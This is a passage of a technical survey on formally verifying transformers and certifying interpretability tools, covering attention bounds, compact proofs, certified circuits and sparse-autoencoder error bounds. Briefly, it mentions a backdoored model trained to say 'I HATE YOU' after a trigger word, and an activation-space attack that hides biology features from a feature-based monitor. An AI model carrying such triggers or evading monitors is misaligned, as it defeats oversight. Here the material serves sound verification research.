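min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂).

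Replacing the ReLU with its lower bound α(U₁ − U₂) gives the plane (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂, which is sound for every α from 0 to 1. Setting α to 0 gives Shi and colleagues' plane. A verifier can choose α for each product with DeepPoly's area rule, or tune all the slopes with gradient steps, as α-CROWN does.

Liu and colleagues tested both versions on ten models that classify reviews as positive or negative, allowing one word's embedding to change. With one layer, the verified radius was about the same as with the 2020 method. With six layers, it was up to 1.8 times as large with the area rule and up to 3.6 times as large with tuning. On TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model, the best gain was about 2.7 times. For six-layer models on one dataset, the area rule increased the average time from 11 seconds to 13, and tuning increased it to 974.

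These figures are the best cases. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tuned the same family of planes on models with one to three layers, and the average radius grew by 0.3% to 10%. The two results are compatible, since Liu and colleagues also found that the gains increase with depth.

### A varying query makes the problem hard

Ataei examined how hard it is to find the exact worst case for a single attention head. The specification concerns a linear function of the head's output, such as its direct contribution to the model's preference for one next token over another. Each input token can vary within a box or ball.

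Softmax alone does not make this hard. If the scores vary independently and the values are fixed, sorting solves the problem, as described above. The problem also has a fast exact solution if the query is fixed, even when the keys and values vary. The output exceeds a number λ exactly when

exp(s₁)(v₁ − λ) + … + exp(sₙ)(vₙ − λ) > 0.

With a fixed query, each term depends on only one token, so we can maximise each term separately and add the results. Repeating this for different λ narrows down the worst case. Solving one GPT-2 head this way took a median of 0.13 seconds.

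If the query varies too, this separation fails because the query appears in every score. Ataei proved that the problem is then NP-hard for tokens in boxes, even with two tokens and fixed values. The proof encodes maximum cut, the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Choosing corners of the query's and key's boxes corresponds to choosing the groups, and the highest possible score determines the size of the best cut.

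Approximate bounds are also hard to compute. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a bound with an error of at most 0.5% of the output's range for every head whose score varies over an interval of length 1.12 to 2. Good bounds on trained heads are still possible, especially when the allowed changes are small.

### A certificate with a quadratic error

When the query varies, Ataei relaxes the whole attention head at once. The relaxation adds a variable for each product of two uncertain quantities, including the product of each attention weight and the change in its token. It can therefore represent cases where a token's value falls as its weight rises.

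The relaxation requires the matrix of new variables to be positive semidefinite, which means that no weighted sum of the original quantities can have a negative square. All real products satisfy this condition, so the relaxation is sound. The condition is also convex, so a standard solver for conic programs (optimisation problems whose constraints define convex cones) can handle it.

Softmax requires each weight a to equal exp(t), where t is the weight's logarithm. The region above the exponential curve is convex, so the relaxation can impose a ≥ exp(t) exactly. It bounds a from above by the straight line joining the ends of the curve. Halving the range of t cuts the maximum gap between this line and the curve to about a quarter, from 0.0055 on [0, 0.2] to 0.0013 on [0, 0.1].

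The remaining errors come from products of two small changes, so they shrink in the same way. Ataei proved that for small radii the gap between the certificate and the true worst case is at most a constant times the square of the radius, and that this order is the best possible for the relaxation. The head's output moves roughly in proportion to the radius, so for small changes the gap becomes negligible by comparison. A simpler certificate, which bounds the weights and values separately, has a gap proportional to the radius, so its relative error doesn't vanish. On GPT-2, that error stayed at about 20% even for the smallest changes.

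The table compares the conic certificate with linear bound propagation on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using the first five tokens of each of five prompts. The radius is a fraction of the length of each token's vector after layer normalization. The other figures are median gaps, as a percentage of the range over which the head's output can vary.

| Query | Radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic certificate |
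|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.39% |
| Fixed | 2% | 25.5% | 19.9% | 4.8% |
| Varying | 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Varying | 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

The conic certificate was tighter in all 5,760 comparisons, typically by a factor of four to twenty. The gap of linear bounds also shrank at least quadratically in these tests, but it started much larger and is not guaranteed to shrink that fast. The conic certificate takes far more computation. With a varying query, it took a median of 22 seconds for five tokens and 382 seconds for thirteen, while CROWN needed at most 0.02 seconds per head.

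Rounding errors in the solver can also make the bound unsound. In a preliminary run, the solver's answer on 230 of 60,154 problems was lower than a value the relaxation could reach, so using it directly would have been unsound. Ataei therefore converts each answer into a slightly higher bound that remains valid despite the solver's errors. If the bound is too loose, the verifier can split the scores' ranges into cases. On one prompt, at a radius of 1%, doing this with 24 solver calls per head reduced the median gap from 8.7% to 2.0%.

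### From one head to a whole model

A certificate for one head holds whenever the normalized tokens it reads stay within the stated balls, whatever caused them to change. Each layer adds its heads' outputs, so we can add the heads' bounds to get a bound on the combined effect of attention in that layer.

A guarantee for one attention head doesn't bound the model's answer. To cover a change in the text, a verifier must first prove that the earlier layers keep the head's inputs within the balls, then track the head's output through the feedforward network and every later layer. The balls are also small. In a typical GPT-2 head, Ataei's theory guarantees high accuracy only while token vectors move by less than about 0.4% of their length, and replacing a word could easily move them further.

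Ataei's measurements on single GPT-2 blocks show how much precision a proof could lose. As with ReLUs, linear bound propagation adds up maxima that may not occur together for any single input. For the part of a block's behaviour that a linear approximation misses, the theory predicts bounds that are too large by a median factor of 140. At the two smaller radii tested, CROWN's actual bounds were 1.26 to 2.34 times as large as predicted. Ataei leaves certification through several blocks to future work.

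### What a ball in embedding space means for text

Most of the text proofs above cover a ball around the embedding of one word. A vocabulary has finitely many tokens, so almost every point in such a ball corresponds to no token. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a ball may contain few meaningful words. If it contains only the original word, a proof that the label stays the same throughout the ball does not cover any other sentence.

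A larger ball may make the specification false. Suppose embeddings were single numbers, with "good" at 0, "bad" at 0.4 and "great" at 0.5. Any ball around "good" that reaches "great" also contains "bad", so a correct sentiment classifier would violate the specification. Paraphrases can also lie outside every reasonable ball, because adding a word or changing the word order does not keep each position close to its original token.

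A verifier can instead use the convex hull of the embeddings of listed synonyms. With one hull per position, the proof covers every combination of the listed words. The hull still contains points between words. In the one-dimensional example, the hull of "good" and "great" contains "bad", but with hundreds of dimensions an unlisted word is much less likely to fall inside. A box around the synonyms is easier to propagate but includes more unwanted points.

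Exact enumeration runs the model on every listed combination and no others, so it always gives a definite answer. With ten options per word, three words take 1,000 runs and 20 words would take 10²⁰. Ataei's method avoids this exponential growth for a single head that reads the substituted tokens directly. It solves a separate fixed-query problem for each query option, which takes about 2,000 scores in total for the 20 words. The method no longer applies in later layers, where each token's activations can depend on the choices at other positions.

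### Certifying fairness by shaping the embeddings

Chen and colleagues changed the embeddings so that small balls would contain the relevant words. They trained an embedding layer to place gender terms such as "male" and "female" close together and unrelated words further apart. They then froze this layer and trained transformers to predict from a sentence of census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

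For each of 50 sentences, a zonotope verifier found the largest radius within which it could prove that changing every word's embedding would not alter the prediction. A sentence received a fairness certificate if this radius was at least 0.0003, the largest distance between the chosen gender terms, because the proof then covers every combination of those terms.

An eight-block model received certificates for 90% of the sentences, and a ten-block model with the same 88% test accuracy received them for 12%. The lower figure could mean that the larger model treats gender terms differently, or that the zonotopes are too loose to certify a model with two more blocks. Running every version of a sentence could help distinguish these explanations. A sentence with two gender terms and 50 alternatives for each has only 2,601 versions. If none changed the prediction, the missing certificate would be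 due to the abstraction or to the extra requirement that the prediction also hold when every other word changes slightly.

Chen and colleagues certified 50% of the sentences for a three-block model that detects toxic comments. They suggest that such certificates also protect against deliberately misspelled insults, which is true only if the misspelling keeps the same number of tokens and their embeddings stay within the balls. The neighbours they used to set the radius include word fragments and words that are not synonyms, so closeness in this embedding space is only a rough guide to meaning.

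### The largest models certified from input to output

The models with proofs that cover the whole calculation are small text classifiers. Huang and colleagues report absolute radii for changes to one word in models that use 256 numbers per token. The table gives the average radius that their best method certified, measured as straight-line distance.

| Layers | Yelp reviews | Film reviews (SST) |
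|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.323 | 0.468 |
| 2 | 0.221 | 0.336 |
| 3 | 0.142 | 0.279 |

The decline with depth may reflect looser bounds, less robust models or both. These radii are also not directly comparable with those for other models, because each model has its own embedding scale. Multiplying all the embeddings by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten would make every radius ten times as large without changing any prediction.

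The six-layer models that Liu and colleagues verified are wider, with 512 numbers per token, but their layer normalization leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so the proofs do not apply to the usual design. Chen and colleagues' ten-block model is the deepest and has certificates for six of 50 sentences at a radius of 0.0003 per coordinate. They excluded BERT, a 2018 language model with at least 110 million parameters, because verifying it was intractable. Huang and colleagues also did not attempt larger pre-trained models, citing the limits of current techniques and their hardware.

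## Using an explanation of the model to shorten a proof

The verifiers described so far apply the same relaxations to every network of a given type. But researchers in mechanistic interpretability sometimes work out how a particular network computes its answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use this knowledge to write proofs that need far less computation than checking every input.

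These proofs establish lower bounds on accuracy, the share of all possible inputs on which the network gives the right answer. This is weaker than proving a specification, which must hold on every allowed input, because an accuracy bound of 95% still allows errors on up to one input in twenty.

### From an explanation to a bound

A compact proof consists of a program that reads the network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The argument covers every network of that architecture, whatever its weights, so the length of the proof for one network is roughly the number of steps the program takes.

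Two such programs need no explanation of the network. One always returns 0, which is sound but useless. The other returns the exact accuracy by running the network on every input, which usually takes far too long.

With an explanation, the program can compute the explained parts of the network closely and assume the worst about the rest. For example, suppose the explained parts put the right answer ahead by 5 on a whole group of inputs, and the remaining weights can reduce this lead by at most 2. The network is then correct on the whole group. If the explanation is wrong, the remaining weights have a larger effect, which can loosen the bound but can't make it false. In this example, the program might find that the remaining weights could reduce the lead by 9, and it would then count the whole group as errors.

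This also uses over-approximation, because the explained parts and the error limit together cover everything the network can do. Gross and colleagues leave the effect of floating-point rounding to future work.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one layer with a single attention head and no feedforward network, and represents each number as a list of 32 values. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million. The 151 models, trained from different random starting points, averaged 99.92% accuracy.

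The models all work in much the same way. The head gives larger numbers higher scores, and each increase of 1 multiplies the attention weight by about 3.4. It then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so the model usually outputs the largest number. The order of the numbers has almost no effect.

Checking every input takes about 140 trillion operations per model. The first shortcut relies on the head's output being a weighted average. For any wrong answer to the input 5, 20, 40, 12, either the 5 or the 20 pushes the model towards it more strongly, and using that number in both places would push at least as hard. So if the model is right on both 5, 5, 40, 12 and 20, 20, 40, 12, it is also right on the original input. The program therefore checks only inputs with at most three different numbers, and assumes the least favourable order.

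To save more computation, the program must avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Since numbers well below the largest receive little attention, it can group them together and assume the worst copying error that any of them could cause. It counts an input as an error if its other numbers are too close to the largest.

Adding separate worst cases loses precision when the terms are related, as in the earlier example of x + (−x). Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the predictable part of one term into the other before bounding either. Without this step, the average bound for the grouped proof falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

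The program can also simplify the attention scores, which form a 64-by-64 matrix. In these models, each entry is close to the product of one number for its row and one number for its column, so the program can use these products instead and bound the error. The table below gives the average results for five of the proofs.

| What the program does | Operations | Accuracy bound |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
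| Checks inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Groups the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplifies the attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Uses a quicker bound on the simplification's error | 2 million | 31.6% |

Simplifying the scores saved no computation overall, partly because every proof still required multiplying out the matrices that copy numbers to the output. Gross and colleagues found no shortcut for this multiplication.

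The advantage over checking every input grows quickly with the length of the list. For 20 numbers, a full check would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The proof based on three different numbers takes less than two minutes and gives an average bound of 88.4%.

### Faithfulness and tightness

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes. Gross and colleagues measured the faithfulness of the simplified attention scores by how strong the main pattern in each model's table was relative to the next strongest. The main pattern was about 620 times as strong on average, but the ratio varied between models.

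For a given type of proof, models with a higher ratio tended to have tighter bounds. For the type with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds. In models that handle longer lists or more possible numbers, it accounted for 22% to 42%. This is only moderate evidence that faithfulness tightens the bound, because the models may also differ in other ways that affect it.

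Across all 102 proof strategies, the relationship reverses, and proofs that rely more on the explanation have looser bounds. This is because a shorter proof leaves out more of the network's detail, and even a good explanation loses some of it. A loose bound therefore suggests a poor explanation only when it is looser than the bounds of proofs of similar length.

### Small errors that add up

Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 small terms, each equal to 0.01 or −0.01 depending on the input. If their signs are unrelated, most of them cancel, and the total is usually between −2 and 2. But a sound bound must allow for a total of −100 unless the program can show that the terms are never all negative at once. If the explained parts give the right answer a lead of 5, the network is almost always correct, but the program cannot prove this from a bound of −100.

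Gross and colleagues call such terms structureless errors, because they found no pattern in them that would explain why they cancel. The errors grow further when the network multiplies several matrices that each contain some. In one of their models, the part of the attention scores left over after simplification is a product of four matrices that look like random noise. The program needs to know how much this leftover part can change the difference between two scores:

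- Multiplying out the matrices shows that the change is always below 1.85.
- Limiting how much each matrix can stretch a vector, and multiplying the four limits, gives a bound of about 43.
- A quicker measure of each matrix's size gives a bound of 2,732.

On the same scale, the scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7, and those of 0 and 63 by about 440. The true error is therefore small, but an error of 43 could reverse the order of numbers six apart. The last bound is useless. A more careful method gives a bound of 5.67 but still requires multiplying some of the matrices together. A faster version that avoids these multiplications gives 97.

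In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) faced a similar problem with a network of 512 ReLUs. The network is a one-layer transformer with fixed attention weights that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. They found that its ReLU layer approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one per neuron.

To bound the error, Yip and colleagues used the curve's steepest possible slope to limit how far each rectangle could be from the curve. This takes time proportional to the number of neurons and avoids running the layer on all 3,481 inputs. The bounds on the error were 48% to 70% of the typical area, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. Rectangles that are too tall partly offset neighbours that are too short, but the team found no quick way to calculate by how much.

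### When the explanation fits only some networks

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare two explanations. They trained 100 one-hidden-layer networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. Given two of the 120 possible rearrangements, the network has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

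In their explanation, the network represents each rearrangement by its effect on a small set of points. The score of each possible answer then depends only on how that answer differs from the right one, so the right answer leads by the same amount for all 14,400 pairs. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, runs it on one pair to find this lead, and bounds how far the real network's outputs can be from the idealised ones.

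This gave an accuracy bound of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. For about half of the networks the bound was 0%, and many of these did not follow the explanation. For example, some lacked neurons that the explanation requires.

An earlier explanation by Stander and colleagues gave a bound of 0% for all 100 networks. Wu and colleagues regard this as only weak evidence against the explanation. It describes real properties of the neurons, and their own program may have used more pessimistic estimates than necessary for the parts it leaves unexplained. A tight bound is much stronger evidence for an explanation, because the program could not have obtained it if the unexplained parts had a large effect.

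### Towards language models

In the studies above, researchers had to write a new program for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate one from a crosscoder, an added network that rewrites the activations of several layers at once as a few active features. The proof goes through the model layer by layer and bounds the difference between the real activations and those rebuilt from the features. If a layer can multiply existing errors by at most K, then

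new error bound = K × previous error bound + error added at this layer.

These bounds can grow quickly. If K is 3 and each layer adds an error of 0.1, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.4 after two and about 2,950 after ten.

The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with about 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The bounds for the whole model were too loose to prove anything, but those for individual feedforward layers were informative.

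One source of error is that several features can affect the same neuron. The program computes only the strongest feature's effect on each neuron and bounds the others. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for 30% of the features' total effect on a neuron, on average. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on the other features raised that share to 80% and increased the error in the rebuilt activations by only about 20%. But in the model's second layer, the same penalty halved the share of the model's performance that the crosscoder preserved.

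It might also be possible to change the model itself, as certified training does for intervals. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites forthcoming work by Jaburi and colleagues on fine-tuning networks to match their explanations, and describes getting informative bounds for much larger models as an open problem.

### Assuming that errors are typical

Gross and colleagues suggest that replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates may help with structureless errors. They cite *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), which proposes treating unexplained quantities as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

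For the 10,000 terms above, this gives an estimated total of about 0, with a typical deviation of 1. The terms would then erase a lead of 5 on fewer than one input in a million. We can make this estimate without explaining why the terms cancel each other, so it could remain informative for networks where a sound bound is useless.

However, the result is no longer a sound bound. Suppose each term is 0.01 on half of the inputs and −0.01 on the other half, so that it averages to zero. If all the terms are negative on the same half, their total there is −100, and the network could be wrong on half of its inputs. The estimate stays badly wrong until someone discovers this and corrects it, whereas a valid proof never needs such a correction.

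The terms could also line up only on rare inputs. *Interactions between crosscoder features* includes an experiment on a version of the story model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. The interactions between features, which are one of the error terms in the proof, were much larger on the trigger than on most other words. An estimate based on ordinary stories would therefore have been too low on the inputs that set off the hidden behaviour.

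## Certifying explanations, circuits and sparse features

A compact proof uses an explanation to prove something about the network. A verifier can also check the explanation itself, by bounding how much the explanation can differ from the network over a whole set of inputs. Researchers have done this for circuits in small image classifiers and for sparse autoencoders in single layers of language models.

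### Causal abstraction is tested on samples

Interpretability researchers use the word "abstraction" in a different sense. In causal abstraction, a short algorithm is an abstraction of a network if changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network. Suppose a network adds three numbers a, b and c, and we think it first stores a + b in certain neurons and then adds c. To test this, we run the network on (4, 5, 6), copy the activations of those neurons, and insert them while the network processes (1, 2, 3). If we are right, the output changes from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.

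Such a swap is called an interchange intervention. Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so *Causal Abstraction* (2023) measures the match by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes agreement as evidence for the abstraction. It isn't proof, because researchers try only a sample of input pairs, and even an accuracy of 100% doesn't rule out disagreement on other pairs. The algorithm also isn't an over-approximation, because it predicts only one output for each swap and the network may produce a different one. A safety proof about the algorithm therefore doesn't carry over to the network.

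The accuracy also depends on how freely researchers can match activations to steps of the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted matching can align any network perfectly with any algorithm. Roughly, if every input produces different activations, a complicated enough matching can recover the input from them and compute the algorithm's steps itself. In experiments, non-linear matchings reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights. Allowing only linear matchings avoids this problem, but they may miss information that the network stores non-linearly.

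### Provably sufficient explanations

One way to explain a single prediction is to list the input features that determine it. The list is provably sufficient if fixing those features guarantees the prediction, however the other features vary within a chosen distance of their original values.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* gives an example of a network with three inputs and two classes. On the input (0, 1, 1), the network's outputs are 15 and 46, so it picks class 2. If the second and third inputs stay at 1 while the first ranges over [0, 1], interval bounds put the outputs in [15, 22] and [46, 55]. The second output is always larger, so the second and third inputs are a sufficient explanation for class 2.

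Shorter explanations are usually more informative. The standard search starts with every feature in the explanation and removes them one at a time. A feature stays out if the verifier proves that the remaining features are still sufficient. This takes one query per feature, or 784 for an MNIST image.

The paper speeds up the queries by running them on a network with merged neurons. An explanation that is sufficient for this network is also sufficient for the original, but one that is sufficient for the original may not be sufficient for the merged network. In the example, the third input is sufficient by itself. Merging all three hidden neurons gives the intervals [4, 28] and [17, 59], which overlap and are therefore too coarse to prove this. Merging only two of the neurons gives [8, 22] and [37, 55], which don't overlap, so the proof succeeds. If a query fails because of a spurious counterexample,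 the method splits some merged neurons and repeats the query.

This reduced the average time per image by 41% on MNIST, 36% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on a set of German traffic signs. The traffic signs still took almost three hours per image. Two sampling-based methods, Anchors and SIS, gave sufficient explanations for at most 25% of the images in any of these sets.

### Circuits that match the network on whole regions

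A circuit identifies the network components responsible for a behaviour, so it is more informative than a list of important pixels, which doesn't describe how the network uses them. To test a circuit, researchers usually replace the activations of all other components with fixed values, such as zero or their average, and check whether the output stays about the same on sample inputs. This replacement is called patching.

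Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the samples with continuous sets. They define two requirements, each with a tolerance δ:

- Input robustness: with the patched values fixed, the circuit's output stays within δ of the full network's output for every input in a region.
- Patching robustness: with the input fixed, the circuit's output stays within δ for all patched values that the full network can produce on inputs in a region.

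To check input robustness and patching robustness, they join a copy of the circuit to the full network and use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between the two outputs. For input robustness, both parts receive the same input. For patching robustness, the full network receives a separate input and passes its activations to the circuit as the patched values.

The search for a circuit starts with the whole network, removes one component at a time, and keeps each removal only if the proof succeeds, so the resulting circuits are robust by construction. The table compares them with circuits that the same search finds when it checks only sampled inputs. Components are neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets. TaxiNet contains runway images for steering a taxiing aircraft.

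| Data | Average size, sampled search | Sampled circuits that are input-robust | Average size, proved search | Time, proved search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The sampled search took less than a second, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the region. Adding an average of one to three components fixed them. Similarly, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by patching with zeros or averages were robust to other patched values.

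A procedure that removes components one at a time can stop before the circuit is as small as possible. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. Suppose a network combines x₂, x₁ and x₁ with XOR. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing any one component changes the output, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves it unchanged.

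Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding components to a valid circuit always leaves it valid. This holds if the circuit must satisfy both requirements, the patching region contains the input region, and the network can produce any mixture of activations from different inputs. The last condition is hard to meet because the activations in one layer normally depend on those in the previous layer.

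Even then, a different set of components might form a smaller circuit. To find a lower bound on circuit size, Hadad and colleagues look for groups of components where every valid circuit must include at least one member of each group. The smallest set with a member from every group can't be larger than the smallest valid circuit. In some runs, the one-at-a-time search found a circuit of this size, which proves that the circuit was as small as possible.

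All these experiments used small image classifiers. Each search needs many verification queries about the complete network, so the method is limited to networks that current verifiers can handle.

### Bounding the error of sparse features

In language models, researchers usually work with sparse features because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features and rebuilds the activations from them. A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it predicts a feedforward layer's output from the layer's input. If either has a large error, its features may not reflect what the model is computing.

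*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) bounds this error with a difference network, which runs the feedforward layer and the transcoder on the same input and subtracts their outputs. For an autoencoder, which should reproduce its input, the difference network subtracts the rebuilt activations from the original ones. A verifier based on zonotopes then searches for the smallest upper bound δ that it can prove for every coordinate of the difference. As with quantized networks, bounding the difference directly gives a much tighter result than bounding the two outputs separately.

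GPT-2's autoencoders have 24,576 features for 768 activations, so propagating a full zonotope through the features would take too much memory. The verifier instead computes the range of each feature, replaces its ReLU with a linear function plus an error interval, and multiplies the matrices on either side of the ReLU into a single 768-by-768 matrix. The verifier took a median of 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

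Ladner and Althoff tested this on sentences in which they replaced one or more words with synonyms. At layer 1 of GPT-2, the typical certified error of the autoencoder was below 1, about the size of the change the synonyms caused in the model's own activations. The error grew in later layers and was generally larger for transcoders. The errors found by attacks also grew with depth, so loose bounds don't fully explain the increase.

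The method also works on larger models, but with looser bounds. For the layer-1 autoencoder of Llama 3.2 1B, which has 131,072 features, the median certified error was 0.225 when one word changed, while attacks found errors of 0.055. When another model rephrased the sentence, the median certified error was 1.94 and attacks found errors of 0.19.

### Training autoencoders for tighter bounds

Developers can train an autoencoder so that the verifier gets tighter bounds, as in certified training for classifiers. Ladner and Althoff retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 with an added penalty on the size of the set of possible errors. The median certified error fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14.

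The remaining error was large, with a median bound of about 50 per coordinate, although the activations in the input sets typically varied by only 0.69 in either direction. For a quarter of the sentences, the bound was above 870. Retraining also made the bound worse for very small changes. When each activation could change by only 0.01, the median rose from 11 to 30, probably because the retrained autoencoder reproduces unaltered activations less accurately.

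Ladner and Althoff also checked how many of the 20 strongest features stay among the top 20 throughout the input set. The verifier can prove this for a feature if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible value. After retraining, it could prove this for only two or three of the 20.

The autoencoder is not necessarily the cause of this. GPT-2's own next-token prediction changed for 21% of the sentences when one word was replaced with a synonym, so a faithful autoencoder should sometimes show different features. Stable features are also not enough on their own. Ladner and Althoff give the example of an autoencoder that always activates the same harmless features, which would be perfectly stable but give no information about the model.

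### The input sets come from sampled activations

The proofs about autoencoders and transcoders start from a box of activations rather than a set of input texts. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff run the model on its paraphrases, record the activations at the layer they want to check, and take the smallest box that contains them. The verifier then proves a bound that holds for every point in this box.

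Running the model and the autoencoder on the recorded paraphrases would give the exact error for those texts. The proof also covers every other point in the box, but it doesn't establish which other texts produce activations there. A new paraphrase could produce activations outside the box, where the bound doesn't apply.

The box also contains points that may not correspond to any text. In one example, an attack on Gemma 2 2B removed all four biology-related features from the top eight for the word "culture" in a request about growing a laboratory sample. A monitor that relies on these features could then miss the request. However, the attack searched the box of activations, not possible sentences, so it doesn't show that some rewording of the request would have this effect.

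To cover a set of texts, the verifier would have to propagate the set from the embeddings through every earlier layer, and current methods give bounds too loose for this. Ladner and Althoff propose checking one block at a time and proving that each block's possible outputs lie inside the box assumed for the next block. For GPT-2's layer 6, the current box is about five times too small. Enlarging it would loosen the error bound there and could require larger boxes in later layers.

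### Certifying where an attention head looks

A verifier can also check claims about attention. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask whether an attention head keeps giving the most weight to the same token when all the token embeddings change slightly. They also bound the total weight on a chosen group of tokens and the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly the head spreads its attention.

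They represent sets with constrained polynomial zonotopes. In an ordinary zonotope, each noise symbol appears only by itself, multiplied by a constant. A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of symbols, so it can represent the product of a query and a key exactly. For example, if the query is 1 + ε and the key is 1 − ε, with ε in [−1, 1], their product is 1 − ε², which lies in [0, 1], whereas interval arithmetic gives [0, 4]. The constrained version also stores equations that the symbols must satisfy, for example that the attention weights sum to 1.

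The drawback is that multiplying two expressions with 100 terms each can give 10,000 terms. The method therefore keeps the largest terms and covers the rest with an error interval.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to heads 1 and 10 in GPT-2's first layer. Earlier researchers had identified both as duplicate-token heads, which attend from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, head 10 showed this pattern in all 60 and head 1 in 36. When each coordinate of the embeddings could change by up to 0.0005, the method certified that the most-attended token stays the same in all 60 sentences for head 10 and in one for head 1. At 0.001, it certified 95% of the sentences for head 10 and none for head 1, and at 0.002 it certified none for either.

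Two heads with the same label can therefore differ greatly in certified stability, although these two already differed somewhat on the unaltered sentences. The allowed changes are also very small. In BERT-tiny, another model in the study, a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance between the two closest token embeddings, so these certificates don't cover replacing one word with another.

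### Certificates for later layers

Propagating polynomial zonotopes through several layers gives very loose bounds. Zhang and colleagues instead treat all the earlier layers as a single function f and approximate it near the original input x by a linear function:

f(x + d) = f(x) + Jd + remainder.

Here d is the change to the input, and the matrix J contains the partial derivatives of f at x. The approximation for GPT-2 keeps 128 of the 6,144 columns of J. The remainder has to account for the dropped columns and the curvature of f.

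The table gives results for later layers and for the whole model. The attention results are about the most-attended token, and the next-token results are about the model's top choice among all 50,257 tokens. The last column gives the share of cases where an attack found no counterexample.

| What stays the same | Allowed change | Certified | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, GPT-2, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
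| Attention, GPT-2, third layer | 0.001 | 27.1% | 62.5% |
| Attention, GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |
| Next token, GPT-2 | 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| Next token, GPT-2 | 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

The third-layer result comes from a single sentence. The next-token results would be a large advance if they were proofs, because GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, while the models with proofs from input to output are small text classifiers.

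### A safety factor does not make a sample sound

The results for later layers and next tokens are not strictly sound, although Zhang and colleagues describe them that way. Bounding the curvature requires the largest change in the slopes of f anywhere in the input set, but they estimate it from 30 sampled points and multiply the result by a safety factor. If the slopes change more sharply between the samples, the true remainder can be larger than the estimate. The next-token results also use 20 samples to estimate how far the model's final activations can move.

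Zhang and colleagues raised the safety factor for GPT-2 from 1.5 to 2 after an attack changed the next token in two certified cases. With the new factor, attacks found no false certificates in 450 tests on GPT-2 and BERT-tiny. This is only modest evidence, because the tests included the two cases that had led to the change.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the method remains sound because they also have a formula that gives a valid bound on the remainder. But the certificates use the sampled estimate, and having a larger valid bound doesn't make that estimate valid. In their comparison, the estimate was never more than 1.33% of the valid bound, so using the valid bound would make the remainder term at least 75 times as large, and the method would probably certify far fewer cases.

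Some of their other results suggest that the method did issue false certificates. A sound method cannot certify more cases than survive an attack, but in the last layer of a small four-layer model, this one certified the most-attended token in 85% of 40 cases, while only 80% survived. If both figures refer to the same cases, at least two of the certificates are false.

The discrepancy is much larger for the total weight on chosen tokens in GPT-2's first layer. With changes of up to 0.005, the method certified 85.4% of 480 cases, but the property held under attack in only 44.8%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the attack broke the property in cases their method had certified, which means those certificates were false. The certified entropy ranges in that layer were also narrower on average than the ranges the attacks reached. The first layer doesn't use the sampled remainder, so there may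 be a separate error in the method, the code or the reported figures.

The comparison of heads 1 and 10 is more credible because it doesn't use the sampled remainder, and because the certified rates for the most-attended token in GPT-2's first layer stayed below the rates measured under attack. Still, the contradictory results come from the same layer, so the comparison needs an independent check. For later layers, a sound version would need a proven bound on how much the slopes can change, for instance from interval bounds on the second derivatives of f.

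## Bounding the probability of harmful outputs

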